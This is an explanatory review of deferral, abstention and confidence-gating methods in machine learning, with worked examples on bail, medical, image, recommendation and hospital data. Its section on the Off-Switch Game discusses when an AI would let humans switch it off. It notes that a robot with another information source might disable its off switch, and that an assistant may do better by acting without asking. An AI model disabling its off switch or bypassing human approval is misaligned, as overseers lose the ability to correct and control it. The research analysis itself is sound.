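### Early experiments with flawed decision-makers

Several years earlier, Madras and colleagues had tested three kinds of simulated decision-maker, each with one extra piece of information. They used the bail records mentioned above and a set of insurance records, from which the model predicted whether a patient had other serious illnesses.

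The accurate decision-maker was wrong on 24% of the bail cases, compared with 29% for the model alone, and on 16% of the patients, compared with 21%. This decision-maker had no training in fairness. The researchers measured fairness by comparing error rates between black and other defendants, and between patients over and under 70. A model trained to defer to this decision-maker achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than one trained with a fixed penalty for passing. Most of the benefit came from the model's fairer decisions on the cases it kept.

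The biased decision-maker was a network trained to have unequal error rates for the two groups. The deferring model counteracted this by handing over cases from the two groups at different rates, and it also adjusted how many cases it handed over overall.

The clearest test of a threshold is the inconsistent decision-maker, whose decisions about younger defendants were partly random. The researchers' simplest method, which set cut-offs on the model's own score, couldn't adapt to this decision-maker because the score doesn't indicate whether a defendant is young. They had to train a separate deferral output that used the details of the case. With a fixed penalty, the first tenth of the cases passed on helped little more than the last tenth. When the decision-maker's weakness was taken into account, roughly the first 40% of the cases passed on improved the system's accuracy, and the groups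 that the system served worst also did better.

The bail experiments favored deferral in one respect. The extra information, which no real judge has, was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, and this reveals the answer for every defendant who did.

### Losses that lead to the right rule

Developers can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, rather than adding the rule to a finished model. The natural aim is to minimise the errors made by whoever decides each case. But the number of errors changes in jumps, whenever a decision flips, so the usual gradient methods can't minimise it directly. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, leads to the optimal deferral rule.

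A loss can look reasonable without being consistent. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for their extension of the loss of Madras and colleagues to problems with many classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a system trained with the extended loss never deferred. During training, the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's did not change, so deferring always seemed worse.

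Their own loss treats "defer" as one more class. The network's outputs s are positive and add up to one, and the loss on a case with true label y is

−log s_y − log s_defer if the expert is right, and −log s_y if the expert is wrong.

Let η_i be the probability of label i on cases of a given kind, and q the chance that the expert is right. The average loss is then

−(sum of η_i · log s_i) − q · log s_defer.

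An expression of this form is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights. The weights sum to 1 + q, so the best outputs are s_i = η_i / (1 + q) and s_defer = q / (1 + q). "Defer" therefore has the largest output when the expert is more likely to be right than the best label, which is the optimal rule when there is no fee.

For a melanoma patient of the common type, the two possible answers have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the doctor is right with probability 0.95. The system's outputs for the two answers and for deferral are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49, so it defers. For a patient of the rare type, the answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the doctor is right with probability 0.5. The outputs are then 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the system answers.

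Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with a method that trains a classifier and a model of the expert separately, then lets the more confident of the two decide. Separate training is also consistent, but it needs more data. With 2,000 training images and an expert who was perfect on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the others, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. With the full training set, and averaged over experts of varying competence, the difference was only about one percentage point. Joint training also helps when the classifier is simple, because it can fit the classifier mainly to the cases the expert gets wrong.

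They also used real human labels for CIFAR-10, drawing one annotator's answer at random for each picture, and these answers were right 95.2% of the time. System accuracy was 96.3% with joint training and 95.1% with separate training, but the jointly trained model acted on only 52% of the pictures, compared with 79% for the separately trained one. The experiment didn't include the cost of the annotators' time, which might well change which method is preferable.

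### Work since 2025

Consistency assumes a model that can represent any rule, which no real model can. For example, a linear classifier might sort one group of patients perfectly, an expert might sort the other group perfectly, and a linear rule might tell the groups apart. A combination without errors then exists, but training with a consistent loss may still miss it, for instance by producing a classifier that compromises between the groups. Later work showed that the 2020 loss doesn't guarantee finding such a combination. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed losses for systems with several experts that do guarantee it and are also consistent in the ordinary sense. When the classifier is fixed and there are more than two experts, counting the classifier as one, their guarantee assumes that at most one expert is right on any given case, which will seldom be true of competent doctors.

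In a test on photographed house numbers with two experts, the new loss was only slightly more accurate, at 96.1% against 95.9% and 95.8% for two older ones. But the classifier kept only 27% of the cases under the new loss, against 65% and 79% under the older ones, so the experts would have far more work. Mao and colleagues set no penalty for using an expert in these tests. If the experts were people, the older losses would probably be the better choice here.

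The value of the fallback can also depend on what information the expert has. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a policy that chooses both an expert and the extra information to acquire for that expert. They prove that a seemingly natural training loss, which multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information, can lead to the wrong expert. In their example, one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with no extra information. One version of the product loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. It picks the second expert because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option that nobody would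 use.

Montreuil and colleagues also point out that a consistent loss can waste data. Extra information is expensive, so many training records will lack it, and a standard loss can't use those records to learn about the options that need it. But every labelled record shows whether some reference expert was right without the extra information, and their method makes use of this. It estimates how often each option fails when the reference expert is right and when the expert is wrong, then weights the two rates by how often each situation occurs. If an option fails 10% of the time when the expert is right and 60% when the expert is wrong, and the expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. In a simulation, the method cut the variance of the estimates by 47.5%. The benefit on real tasks was modest. The average cost per decision, counting errors and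 fees, fell from 0.584 to 0.576 in a fact-checking test and from 0.258 to 0.253 in fraud detection.

A system in use may also need to change how much it defers, for example when a clinic loses a radiologist. Soen and colleagues designed their losses with this in mind. They train a scorer to distinguish two reweighted copies of the same data, one emphasising cases on which the model does well and the other cases on which the expert does well. In the simplest versions, the score amounts to the ratio p(x)/q(x), and the system defers when the ratio is low. With no fee, deferring when the ratio is below one is the same as deferring when p(x) − q(x) is negative. With a fee, the ratio and the difference can favour deferring different cases. A case with p = 0.20 and q = 0.30 has a lower ratio than one with p = 0.75 and q = 0.90, but deferring gains 0.10 on the first and 0.15 on the second.

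They prove that, for any one fee, suitable settings make the rule match the optimal one when only errors count. A different fee requires different settings, and therefore retraining. In their tests, though, moving the threshold without retraining worked well across deferral rates, and on damaged data the method usually ranked first or second. A rule that predicts q(x) − p(x) directly avoids retraining in principle, because a new fee changes only the threshold applied to the prediction.

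## Choosing between abstaining and asking someone better informed

A threshold or a deferral rule compares the system's own answer with a single fallback. Suppose a birdwatching app identifies which of two similar species a photo shows. It can also send the photo to an ornithologist for a fee, or reply that it doesn't know. Chow's theory assigns a penalty to giving no answer but doesn't include asking an expert, and the theory of deferral to one expert leaves out giving no answer. A theory with several experts, such as the one in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), could represent all three options by treating "no answer" as one of the experts.

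To choose well, though, the app has to identify why it is uncertain. If the bird is a species that was rare in its training data, the ornithologist will probably recognise it. If the photo is blurred, she can do little better than the app, and her fee is wasted.

### Reducible and irreducible loss

Peale and colleagues assume that the stronger source knows the true probability of each answer given the input, so no other source could have a lower expected loss. This splits the expected loss of the weak model (here, the app's own) into two parts. The irreducible loss, I, is what even the best source would lose, because of noise or ambiguity in the case itself. The reducible loss, R, is the rest, which the stronger source would remove. With a fee α for routing a case to the stronger source and a fixed penalty β for abstaining, the three actions cost

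- I + R for answering with the weak model,
- I + α for routing,
- β for abstaining.

The irreducible loss cancels when we compare the first two, so routing beats answering when R > α. Routing beats abstaining when I < β − α, and answering beats abstaining when I + R < β. The system should therefore

- answer when R < α and I + R < β,
- route when R > α and I < β − α,
- abstain when I > β − α and I + R > β.

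At the boundary between two actions, both are equally good. If the fee for routing is at least as high as the penalty for abstaining, routing is never better than abstaining.

Suppose an error incurs a loss of 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, and the app is used on two invented groups of photos. It gets 55% of the photos in each group right, so its expected loss per photo is 0.45 in both.

| | Sharp photos of a rare bird | Blurred photos |
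|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Reducible loss | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Cost of answering | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cost of routing | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Cost of abstaining | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best action | route | abstain |

If the app's confidence is 0.55 for both sharp and blurred photos, a rule that uses only confidence must treat them alike. With groups of equal size, the average loss is 0.325 for routing every photo and 0.30 for abstaining on every photo. Routing the sharp photos and abstaining on the blurred ones reduces it to 0.225. Acting is worse than the best fallback in both groups, by 0.30 for sharp photos and 0.15 for blurred ones.

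*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) presents a three-way rule based on confidence alone. In its cascades of language models, every model but the last has two confidence thresholds. The model answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, passes the question to the next model if its confidence is between the two, and makes the whole system abstain if its confidence is below the lower one. This works to the extent that small and large models fail on the same questions, because the small model's very low confidence is then a sign that the large one is likely to fail too.

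On six benchmarks, letting every model abstain, not just the last, lowered a combined loss by 2.2% on average. Costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1%. Results on individual benchmarks ranged from 2% worse to 7.3% better. Peale and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore better supported for the guarantees than for the combination. But two thresholds on one score still can't separate the sharp photos from the blurred ones.

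### Learning the split from repeated labels

Nobody observes the true probabilities, so the two losses have to be estimated. Ordinary calibration doesn't help estimate them, because it requires that answers given with 55% confidence be right 55% of the time, which is true of both groups of photos.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why, when the model can't tell the cases in a group apart, two independent labels per case can reveal the difference but one can't. Suppose that five in nine of the sharp photos show species A with probability 0.95, and the rest with probability 0.05. Of the blurred photos, three in four show species A with probability 0.6, and the rest with probability 0.4. An ornithologist whose labels follow these probabilities would write "A" on 55% of the photos in either group. Two such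 ornithologists working independently would disagree on 9.5% of the sharp photos and 48% of the blurred ones.

A higher-order predictor outputs a mixture of probabilities, such as "0.95 for some of these photos, 0.05 for the others", instead of a single probability. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases for which it predicts a given mixture, the true probabilities occur in the proportions that mixture gives. Peale and colleagues build such a predictor from an existing model.

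1. Collect a set of cases with several independent labels each.
2. Sort the cases into bins by the weak model's preferred answer and its confidence in that answer.
3. For each case, store the model's prediction and the share of labels that each answer received.
4. For a new case, find its bin, treat the stored label shares as true probabilities, and compute the average irreducible and reducible loss in the bin.
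5. Add the fee and the penalty, and take the cheapest action.

The loss function, α and β come in only at the last two steps, so changing them requires no retraining.

With few labels per case, the fourth step underestimates the irreducible loss. Two labels on a hopeless photo agree about half the time, and when they do, the method treats the photo as clear. For squared error, k labels capture on average only 1 − 1/k of the irreducible loss. The rest is counted as reducible loss, which makes routing look better than it is. Ahdritz and colleagues provide a correction, which Peale and colleagues recommend for small k but left out of their own experiments for simplicity.

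The guarantee limits regret, the average extra cost compared with the best rule that uses only the weak model's prediction. If the predicted mixtures are within a distance ε of the true ones and no loss exceeds B, the regret is at most B·ε. The proof shows that the estimated cost of each action is off by at most B·ε/2. The system picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. At worst, its estimate for that action is too low by B·ε/2 and its estimate for the action with the lowest true cost is too high by the same amount, so the chosen action's true cost is at most B·ε above the minimum. The bound holds for every fee, every penalty and every bounded loss minimized on average by reporting the true probabilities.

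It can still be a weak bound. For a yes-or-no question, the general result of Ahdritz and colleagues allows for an extra error in ε of up to 1/√k when there are k labels per case. With 100 labels that is 0.1, as much as the whole routing fee in the example. (Squared error is an exception, since two labels per case are enough to estimate its irreducible part.)

The app is also compared only with the best single action for each bin, which is a fairly modest standard. If the app bins its photos by answer and confidence alone, the sharp and blurred ones share a bin. The best single action for that bin is abstaining, with a loss of 0.30, so an app that abstains has no regret by this measure, although a loss of 0.225 was possible. Peale and colleagues therefore suggest also binning by features such as blurriness. In one of their simulations, ten bins based on the input allowed better routing than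 thirty based on the model's predictions.

### How much the split helps in practice

The clearest gain came on simulated data, where Peale and colleagues could set the true probabilities. They drew 100 labels for each of 5,000 calibration cases and tested on 500,000 more. Routing by estimated reducible loss clearly beat routing by total uncertainty, which used many of its limited referrals on cases that the stronger source couldn't improve. With a different pattern of noise, the two methods did almost equally well, because the weak model was also most mistaken on the noisiest cases.

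Real data looked more like the second pattern. The team used three sets in which people often disagree about the label:

- CIFAR-10H, with 10,000 small photographs and at least 47 labels for each,
- SNLI, with 10,000 test pairs of sentences and five labels for each pair, saying whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither,
- ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of the 3,113 sentence pairs used.

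The weak models were right on 87% of the photographs and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Half of each set was used for calibration and half for testing. With uncalibrated weak models, the new method did much better than plain total uncertainty. Once the models were well calibrated, most methods, including total uncertainty, came close to the best routing that the bins allowed, and the new method's advantage mostly disappeared. That advantage therefore probably came from correcting the probabilities rather than from splitting the loss. Peale and colleagues suspect that the models' training or the choice of bins explains why so little advantage remained, since irreducible loss did vary within the data.

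Two other tests were more favourable. In the first, a model trained directly to predict the reducible loss matched or beat the new method while the loss function stayed the same. When the loss function changed, that model got worse on SNLI and the new method did not. The second test, also on SNLI, was of the three-way rule, with a fee of 0.05 and a penalty for abstaining that ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The three-way rule had a lower overall loss than rules that could only answer or route, or only answer or abstain. An extra option should have this effect if the estimates are any good. The comparison didn't include a harder test, such as a rule like that of Zellinger and colleagues, which uses two thresholds on one confidence score.

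Geng (2026), in *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts*, also found total uncertainty hard to beat. In this simulation, a policy receives two noisy scores, representing audio and video, and can request a third, representing text, before it answers or abstains. Geng trained a model to predict how much the third score would improve the result. When the policy could request the score for 10% or 25% of cases, choosing them with this model beat choosing at random. Requesting the score where the first two were least decisive did better at every request rate, and at 50% and above the trained model made results worse than requesting no scores. The test included kinds of corruption absent from training, which may have hurt the trained model. Before paying for repeated labels, a team would benefit from checking whether reducible loss and total uncertainty rank its own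 cases differently.

Repeated labels aren't always available. Ahdritz and colleagues note, for example, that a patient's health outcome happens only once. Where several people can label a case, the method treats their answers as independent draws from the true probabilities, so if all the ornithologists share a mistaken belief about the rare bird, their agreement will look like certainty.

The stronger source can be imperfect, but it must be at least as good as the weak model on every case, which rules out a specialist. Peale and colleagues extend the guarantee to several sources if each one's expected loss is a known function of the true probabilities. A single birdwatcher whose answers match those probabilities would be wrong on 9.5% of the sharp photos. If she charged 0.02, the total expected loss from asking her would be 0.115, less than the 0.15 for the ornithologist.

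### The Off-Switch Game

So far the ornithologist has had to name a species. Suppose she may also reply that the photo is inconclusive, at the same penalty of 0.3. Routing a blurred photo to her then costs 0.40 instead of 0.50. If she also charged nothing, it would cost 0.30, the same as abstaining, and asking her would never be worse than any other action.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), though their purpose was to find out when an AI system would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot considers an action whose value to a human is U. The robot wants what is best for her but is unsure of U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

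Acting at once gives U, and switching off gives 0. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting gives whichever is larger, U or 0. For any value of U, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. The same must then be true on average, whatever the robot believes about U:

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0).

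Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the terms of the bird example, all of the robot's uncertainty is reducible, because the human knows the answer.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it believes the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

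The second margin is so small that if asking took up time worth 1, the confident assistant should just book, while the less confident one should still ask. Mistakes can also reverse the confident assistant's decision. Suppose the assistant mishears Alice with probability e, taking yes for no and no for yes. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e to the confident assistant, which falls below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%. The less confident assistant should keep asking until e reaches about 31%.

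Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the general trade-off for a human who makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the better of the other two options by

σ² · (average slope of the human's approval) − |μ| · (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with U. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track the action's real value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the switch were pressed at random. Their example of a human who shouldn't get the switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car has no uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive safely to preschool, and the child's decisions would carry almost no information about whether it was doing so.

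Making the robot less certain strengthens its reason to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. Neth adds that some agents, including those that give extra weight to the worst outcome, don't always value information, because the answer might mislead them.

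### When the human knows less than the robot

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the rest, including a rational human, free advice and a shared goal. It shows that the robot may then do better by sometimes acting without asking.

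In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

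If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average result over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average result is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, a mistake she would have prevented, but she can learn from its requests because it never asks about legacy code.

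Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is still an optimal policy if the human's observations reveal everything about the situation that the assistant's do. The assistant never needs to wait if its observations reveal everything that hers do. Between these extremes, a better-informed human can get fewer requests. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the human sees only the first digit of the version. If she sees the full number, it should run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3.

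In the file example, the assistant can solve the problem by sending the code type along with the request. She can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, always waiting is optimal again if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, but this is not guaranteed if it can pass on only part of it. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting, even though the extra message never lowers the best achievable result.

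For an app or a hospital, the value of asking an expert depends on what she receives as well as what she knows. An ornithologist who gets the photo without the place and date, which the app may have used, could do worse than the app on the cases it sends her.

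## Falling back to a default ranking

A film service that is unsure what a subscriber wants usually has no expert to ask, so it falls back on its default list. In a ranked system, acting means changing the order the user would otherwise see. Doku extends the idea to advertising auctions, where the default is a bid based on context alone, and to patient queues, where the default is manual review.

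A default list has usually been in use already, so the service has records of how people respond to it but may have none for the new ranking. Researchers studying deferral tend to have the opposite problem, because they can measure the model's accuracy on labelled data but an expert's decisions are expensive to collect.

The confidence gate that Doku studies is a confidence threshold, t. The Confidence Gate Theorem gives the exact condition under which interventions become more accurate as t rises.

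### The theorem and its proof

Let SA(t) be the selective accuracy at threshold t, with each intervention counting as 1 if it was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. Doku proves that SA(t) never falls as t rises if and only if the following condition, C2, holds for every pair of confidence levels a < b:

accuracy on cases with confidence from a up to b ≤ accuracy on all cases with confidence b or higher.

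An interval that breaks this condition is an inversion zone. To see why the condition is the right one, note that raising the threshold from a to b drops the cases in between. If w is the share of the cases at or above a that are also at or above b, then

SA(a) = w · SA(b) + (1 − w) · (accuracy on the dropped cases).

So SA(a) is a weighted average of the accuracy on the cases kept and the accuracy on the cases dropped. It is no higher than SA(b) exactly when the dropped cases were no more accurate than the kept ones. Requiring this for every a and b gives C2. (Doku's statement of C2 counts cases with confidence exactly b on both sides, while the proof counts them only on the upper side. Over all pairs a and b, the two versions are equivalent.)

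In the ten-case example, C2 fails for a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, because the one case between them was correct.

A stronger condition, C1, requires that whenever the system is more confident about one case than another, it is at least as likely to be accurate on the first. If C1 holds, the system is at least as likely to be accurate on any case a threshold keeps as on any case it drops, so C2 holds too. Doku writes that the conditions "essentially require that confidence means what it should", and recommends checking them on held-out data before turning on a gate.

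### Checking C1 and C2

The recommended check for C1 is a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy. For C2, Doku sorts the cases into confidence bands and looks for inversions, where a higher band is less accurate than a lower one. Both checks can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are four bands of equal size, and accuracy is constant within each band.

| Confidence band | Accuracy in the band | Selective accuracy when acting from this band up |
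|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.50 | 0.738 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.817 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 0.950 |

The third band is less accurate than the second, so the check for inversions raises an alarm. But selective accuracy rises at every step, and C2 holds, because it compares the second band's accuracy of 0.80 with the average of everything above it, which is 0.825. A team that responded to the alarm might retrain its confidence model or stop acting on the two middle bands, even though nothing was wrong with the gate.

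If the accuracies are reordered to 0.50, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.80, selective accuracy falls from 0.875 to 0.80 at the last step, so C2 fails. The rank correlation between band and accuracy is 0.8 in both versions, and C1 fails in both, so a positive correlation does not guarantee either condition.

The better check for C2 is to compute selective accuracy at each threshold and see whether it ever falls. The result still depends on the width of the bands, because a wide band can hide an inversion and a narrow one may contain too few cases to measure.

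### Missing data and missing context

Why would confidence ever fail to track accuracy? Doku starts from a simple model of the thing the system is predicting, such as a film rating:

Y = f(x) + g(x, t) + noise.

Here f(x) is stable, such as a person's general taste, and g(x, t) depends on circumstances at time t, such as the person's mood or the season. Structural uncertainty comes from having too little data to estimate f, as with a new user or a rare diagnosis. Contextual uncertainty comes from g, which the system doesn't observe.

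The distinction matters because many systems use the amount of data as their confidence signal. The number of past ratings is a reasonable guide to how well the system has estimated f, but it doesn't show that a subscriber with 500 ratings has just had a baby and now watches cartoons. Doku therefore predicts that gating on counts will work when uncertainty is mainly structural and fail when it is mainly contextual, but presents this as a hypothesis to test rather than a consequence of the theorem.

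The main test used MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings. Matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation method that describes each user and film by a few numbers, predicted ratings on three train-test splits. The cold-user split held out entire users, the cold-item split held out entire films, and the temporal split trained on early ratings and tested on later ones. On the cold-user split, the confidence signal was the number of ratings the film had; on the cold-item split, it was the number the user had given; and on the temporal split, it was the smaller of the two.

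The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error, in stars, on the ratings that remain after the gate hands over the least confident 5% to 25%. The theorem is about right-or-wrong outcomes, but its proof uses only averages, so it also applies to squared error.

| Split and confidence signal | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-user, rating count | 1.057 | 1.034 | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.015 | 1.012 |
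| Cold-item, rating count | 1.068 | 1.067 | 1.063 | 1.063 | 1.062 | 1.062 |
| Temporal, rating count | 1.027 | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.034 | 1.035 |
| Temporal, random order | 1.027 | 1.028 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.025 | 1.028 |
| Temporal, recency | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Temporal, predicted error | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.022 | 1.023 | 1.018 | 1.016 |
| Temporal, disagreement of five models | 1.024 | 1.014 | 1.008 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 1.001 |

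With new users, the error fell at every step. With new films, it fell at every step but the last, when it rose by 0.0001, and the total gain was tiny. On the temporal split, the count helped for the first 10% of ratings dropped and then did harm. By 25%, the error was larger than if the system had dropped ratings at random, because the gate was discarding some of the better predictions. The rank correlation between count and accuracy on this split was weak (0.043) but positive and highly significant, so a team relying on that check would have approved the gate.

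Doku summarises each curve by its number of violations, which are steps where the error goes up. The curves for counts and random order both have three violations. This measure gives a rise of 0.0001 the same weight as a rise of 0.007, so the curves themselves are more informative.

Better signals helped a good deal. The strongest was disagreement among five copies of the model trained from different random starting points. Signals based on recency, such as the time since the user's last rating, also did better than counts. But adding counts to the recency features gave worse results than recency alone, with an error of 1.043 at 25% for one type of model and 1.032 for another. In the second model, the count dominated the other features.

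### Two remedies that didn't work

Many teams train a classifier to spot exceptional cases and intervene on those, instead of using a confidence gate. Doku tried this on MovieLens, defining an exception as a rating where the model's error was larger than 95% of its errors on the training ratings. Exceptions were about three times as common in the test data as in the training data, and the classifier was worse at finding them. Its chance of scoring a random exception above a random ordinary case fell from about 0.71 in training to between 0.61 and 0.62 in testing. Guessing would give 0.5.

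Doku concludes that exception labels are an unreliable basis for intervention. That seems too strong, because the "predicted error" row in the table comes from a similar method, a classifier trained to recognise large errors. It produced the second-best curve at 25%, which shows that even a mediocre classifier can be a useful gate.

The other remedy was to recalibrate the gate as time passed. Doku divided the 20,000 later ratings into four blocks and, before each block, used the previous one to re-estimate how accuracy depended on the count. With 15% of ratings handed over, the average error was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without. The whole difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier block to learn from. Over the other three, the two versions differ by less than 0.001. So recalibration didn't help, but the experiment gives little reason to think it does harm. Doku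 explains convincingly that the order of the cases was what had gone wrong, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order.

### How much the drift result can bear

Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under contextual drift comes mainly from this one split of one data set. There are also reasons to doubt that the split measures drift.

Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied MovieLens users who joined between 2015 and 2018 and rated at least 35 films. About 49% of them entered all their ratings within a single day, and more than 85% within five days, which left little time for their tastes to change. They were mostly rating films they had already seen, from lists the site showed them.

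Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *SplitLight* for two other MovieLens sets, where the median user was active for about an hour. When they held out the latest tenth of the ratings in the larger set, 82.6% of the test users were new. Neither team examined the 100K set that Doku used. If it is similar, the temporal split also contains many new users and mixes missing data with drift. Every new user has a count of zero, so the gate could not have ranked those cases and would have dropped them in arbitrary order.

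The hypothesis is still plausible, because a count of old ratings can't show that someone's circumstances have changed. But a fair test needs people with long rating histories whose behaviour then shifts.

### Shoppers and patients

Doku ran further tests on three online browsing and advertising datasets. A model scored each session by how strongly the visitor's behaviour suggested an intention to buy, and the scores defined confidence tiers. The outcome was the conversion rate, the share of sessions that ended in a purchase or similar response.

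| Data set | Sessions tested | High confidence | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailRocket | 20,000 | 4.4% | 0.9% | no sessions |
| Criteo | 844,059 | 14.48% | 7.56% | 4.79% |
| Yoochoose | 150,000 | 11.57% | 3.40% | 1.73% |

The order is right in all three. An earlier, hand-tuned score on Criteo had put the low tier (9.31%) above the medium tier (6.92%), and a trained model using the same features corrected the order. Doku counts the earlier result as a violation of C2, but it violated C2 only if the low tier was also higher than the medium and high tiers taken together.

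On RetailRocket, session length separated buyers from browsers about as well as the trained model did. Tiering by session length put 30% of sessions in the high tier, where 10.24% converted, compared with 2.20% in the medium tier. The trained model's high tier covered 80% of sessions, which Doku considers more practical because a gate that rejects most traffic has limited use.

The tests don't show whether coverage is an advantage here, because that depends on what the system would do with those sessions, and the tests didn't change any rankings. They showed only that the visitors the model predicted would buy did buy more often. That doesn't mean a different ranking would affect purchases, since a visitor who has spent half an hour comparing two kettles will probably buy one whatever order the page shows them in.

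*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of this problem with a model of viewing choices fitted to data on two million Netflix users. It compares the chance that a user watches a title the system has picked for her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Selection accounted for 51.3% of the gap, since the chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% was the effect of recommending the title to anyone, and 41.9% arose because the chosen users responded more to the recommendation. Counting only plays would overstate the recommender's effect by about a factor of two, because it would include the whole gap.

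The last test used MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. A model assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of twelve care pathways and was scored on whether each assignment was correct.

| Threshold | Share of stays assigned automatically | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

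Confidence is clearly informative here, since accuracy rose with confidence across all five bands. But at the 0.6 threshold, the gate would still leave 92% of stays for manual review. Doku suggests that 86% accuracy might be enough for low-risk pathways such as routine follow-up after surgery. The reviewers' accuracy on the same stays is unknown.

The structural uncertainty explanation is less well supported than the result itself. Measures of data quantity and context together explained only about 3% of the variation in confidence. Doku says the main evidence for structural uncertainty in these records is the smooth rise in selective accuracy, but structural uncertainty is supposed to explain that same rise. Avoiding this circular reasoning would require classifying the uncertainty in a data set before testing whether the gate works.

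### When better interventions make a worse system

The theorem leaves out the default, so a gate can satisfy C1 and C2 perfectly and still make the whole system worse. One example has three bands of equal size.

| Confidence band | Success when acting | Success of the default | Advantage of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

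Raising the threshold gives the following results.

| The system acts on | Selective accuracy | System value |
|---|---|---|
| all three bands | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| the middle and high bands | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| the high band only | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Each step makes the interventions look better but leaves users worse off. In the low band, the gate replaces a system that is right half the time with a default that is right less than a third of the time. The best policy reverses the gate, acting on the low and middle bands and showing the default on the high one, for a system value of about 0.72.

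None of Doku's experiments measured whether an intervention did better than the default would have. The MovieLens results do allow a comparison with one possible default, which is to rank films by their average rating and give everyone the same list. On the temporal split, where the gate failed, the personalised model predicted ratings slightly better than those averages did, with an error of 1.027 against 1.037. On the cold-user split, where the gate succeeded, the model predicted slightly worse, at 1.057 against 1.051. The margins are small and rating error is only a rough guide to ranking quality, but a monotone curve evidently doesn't show that acting is worthwhile.

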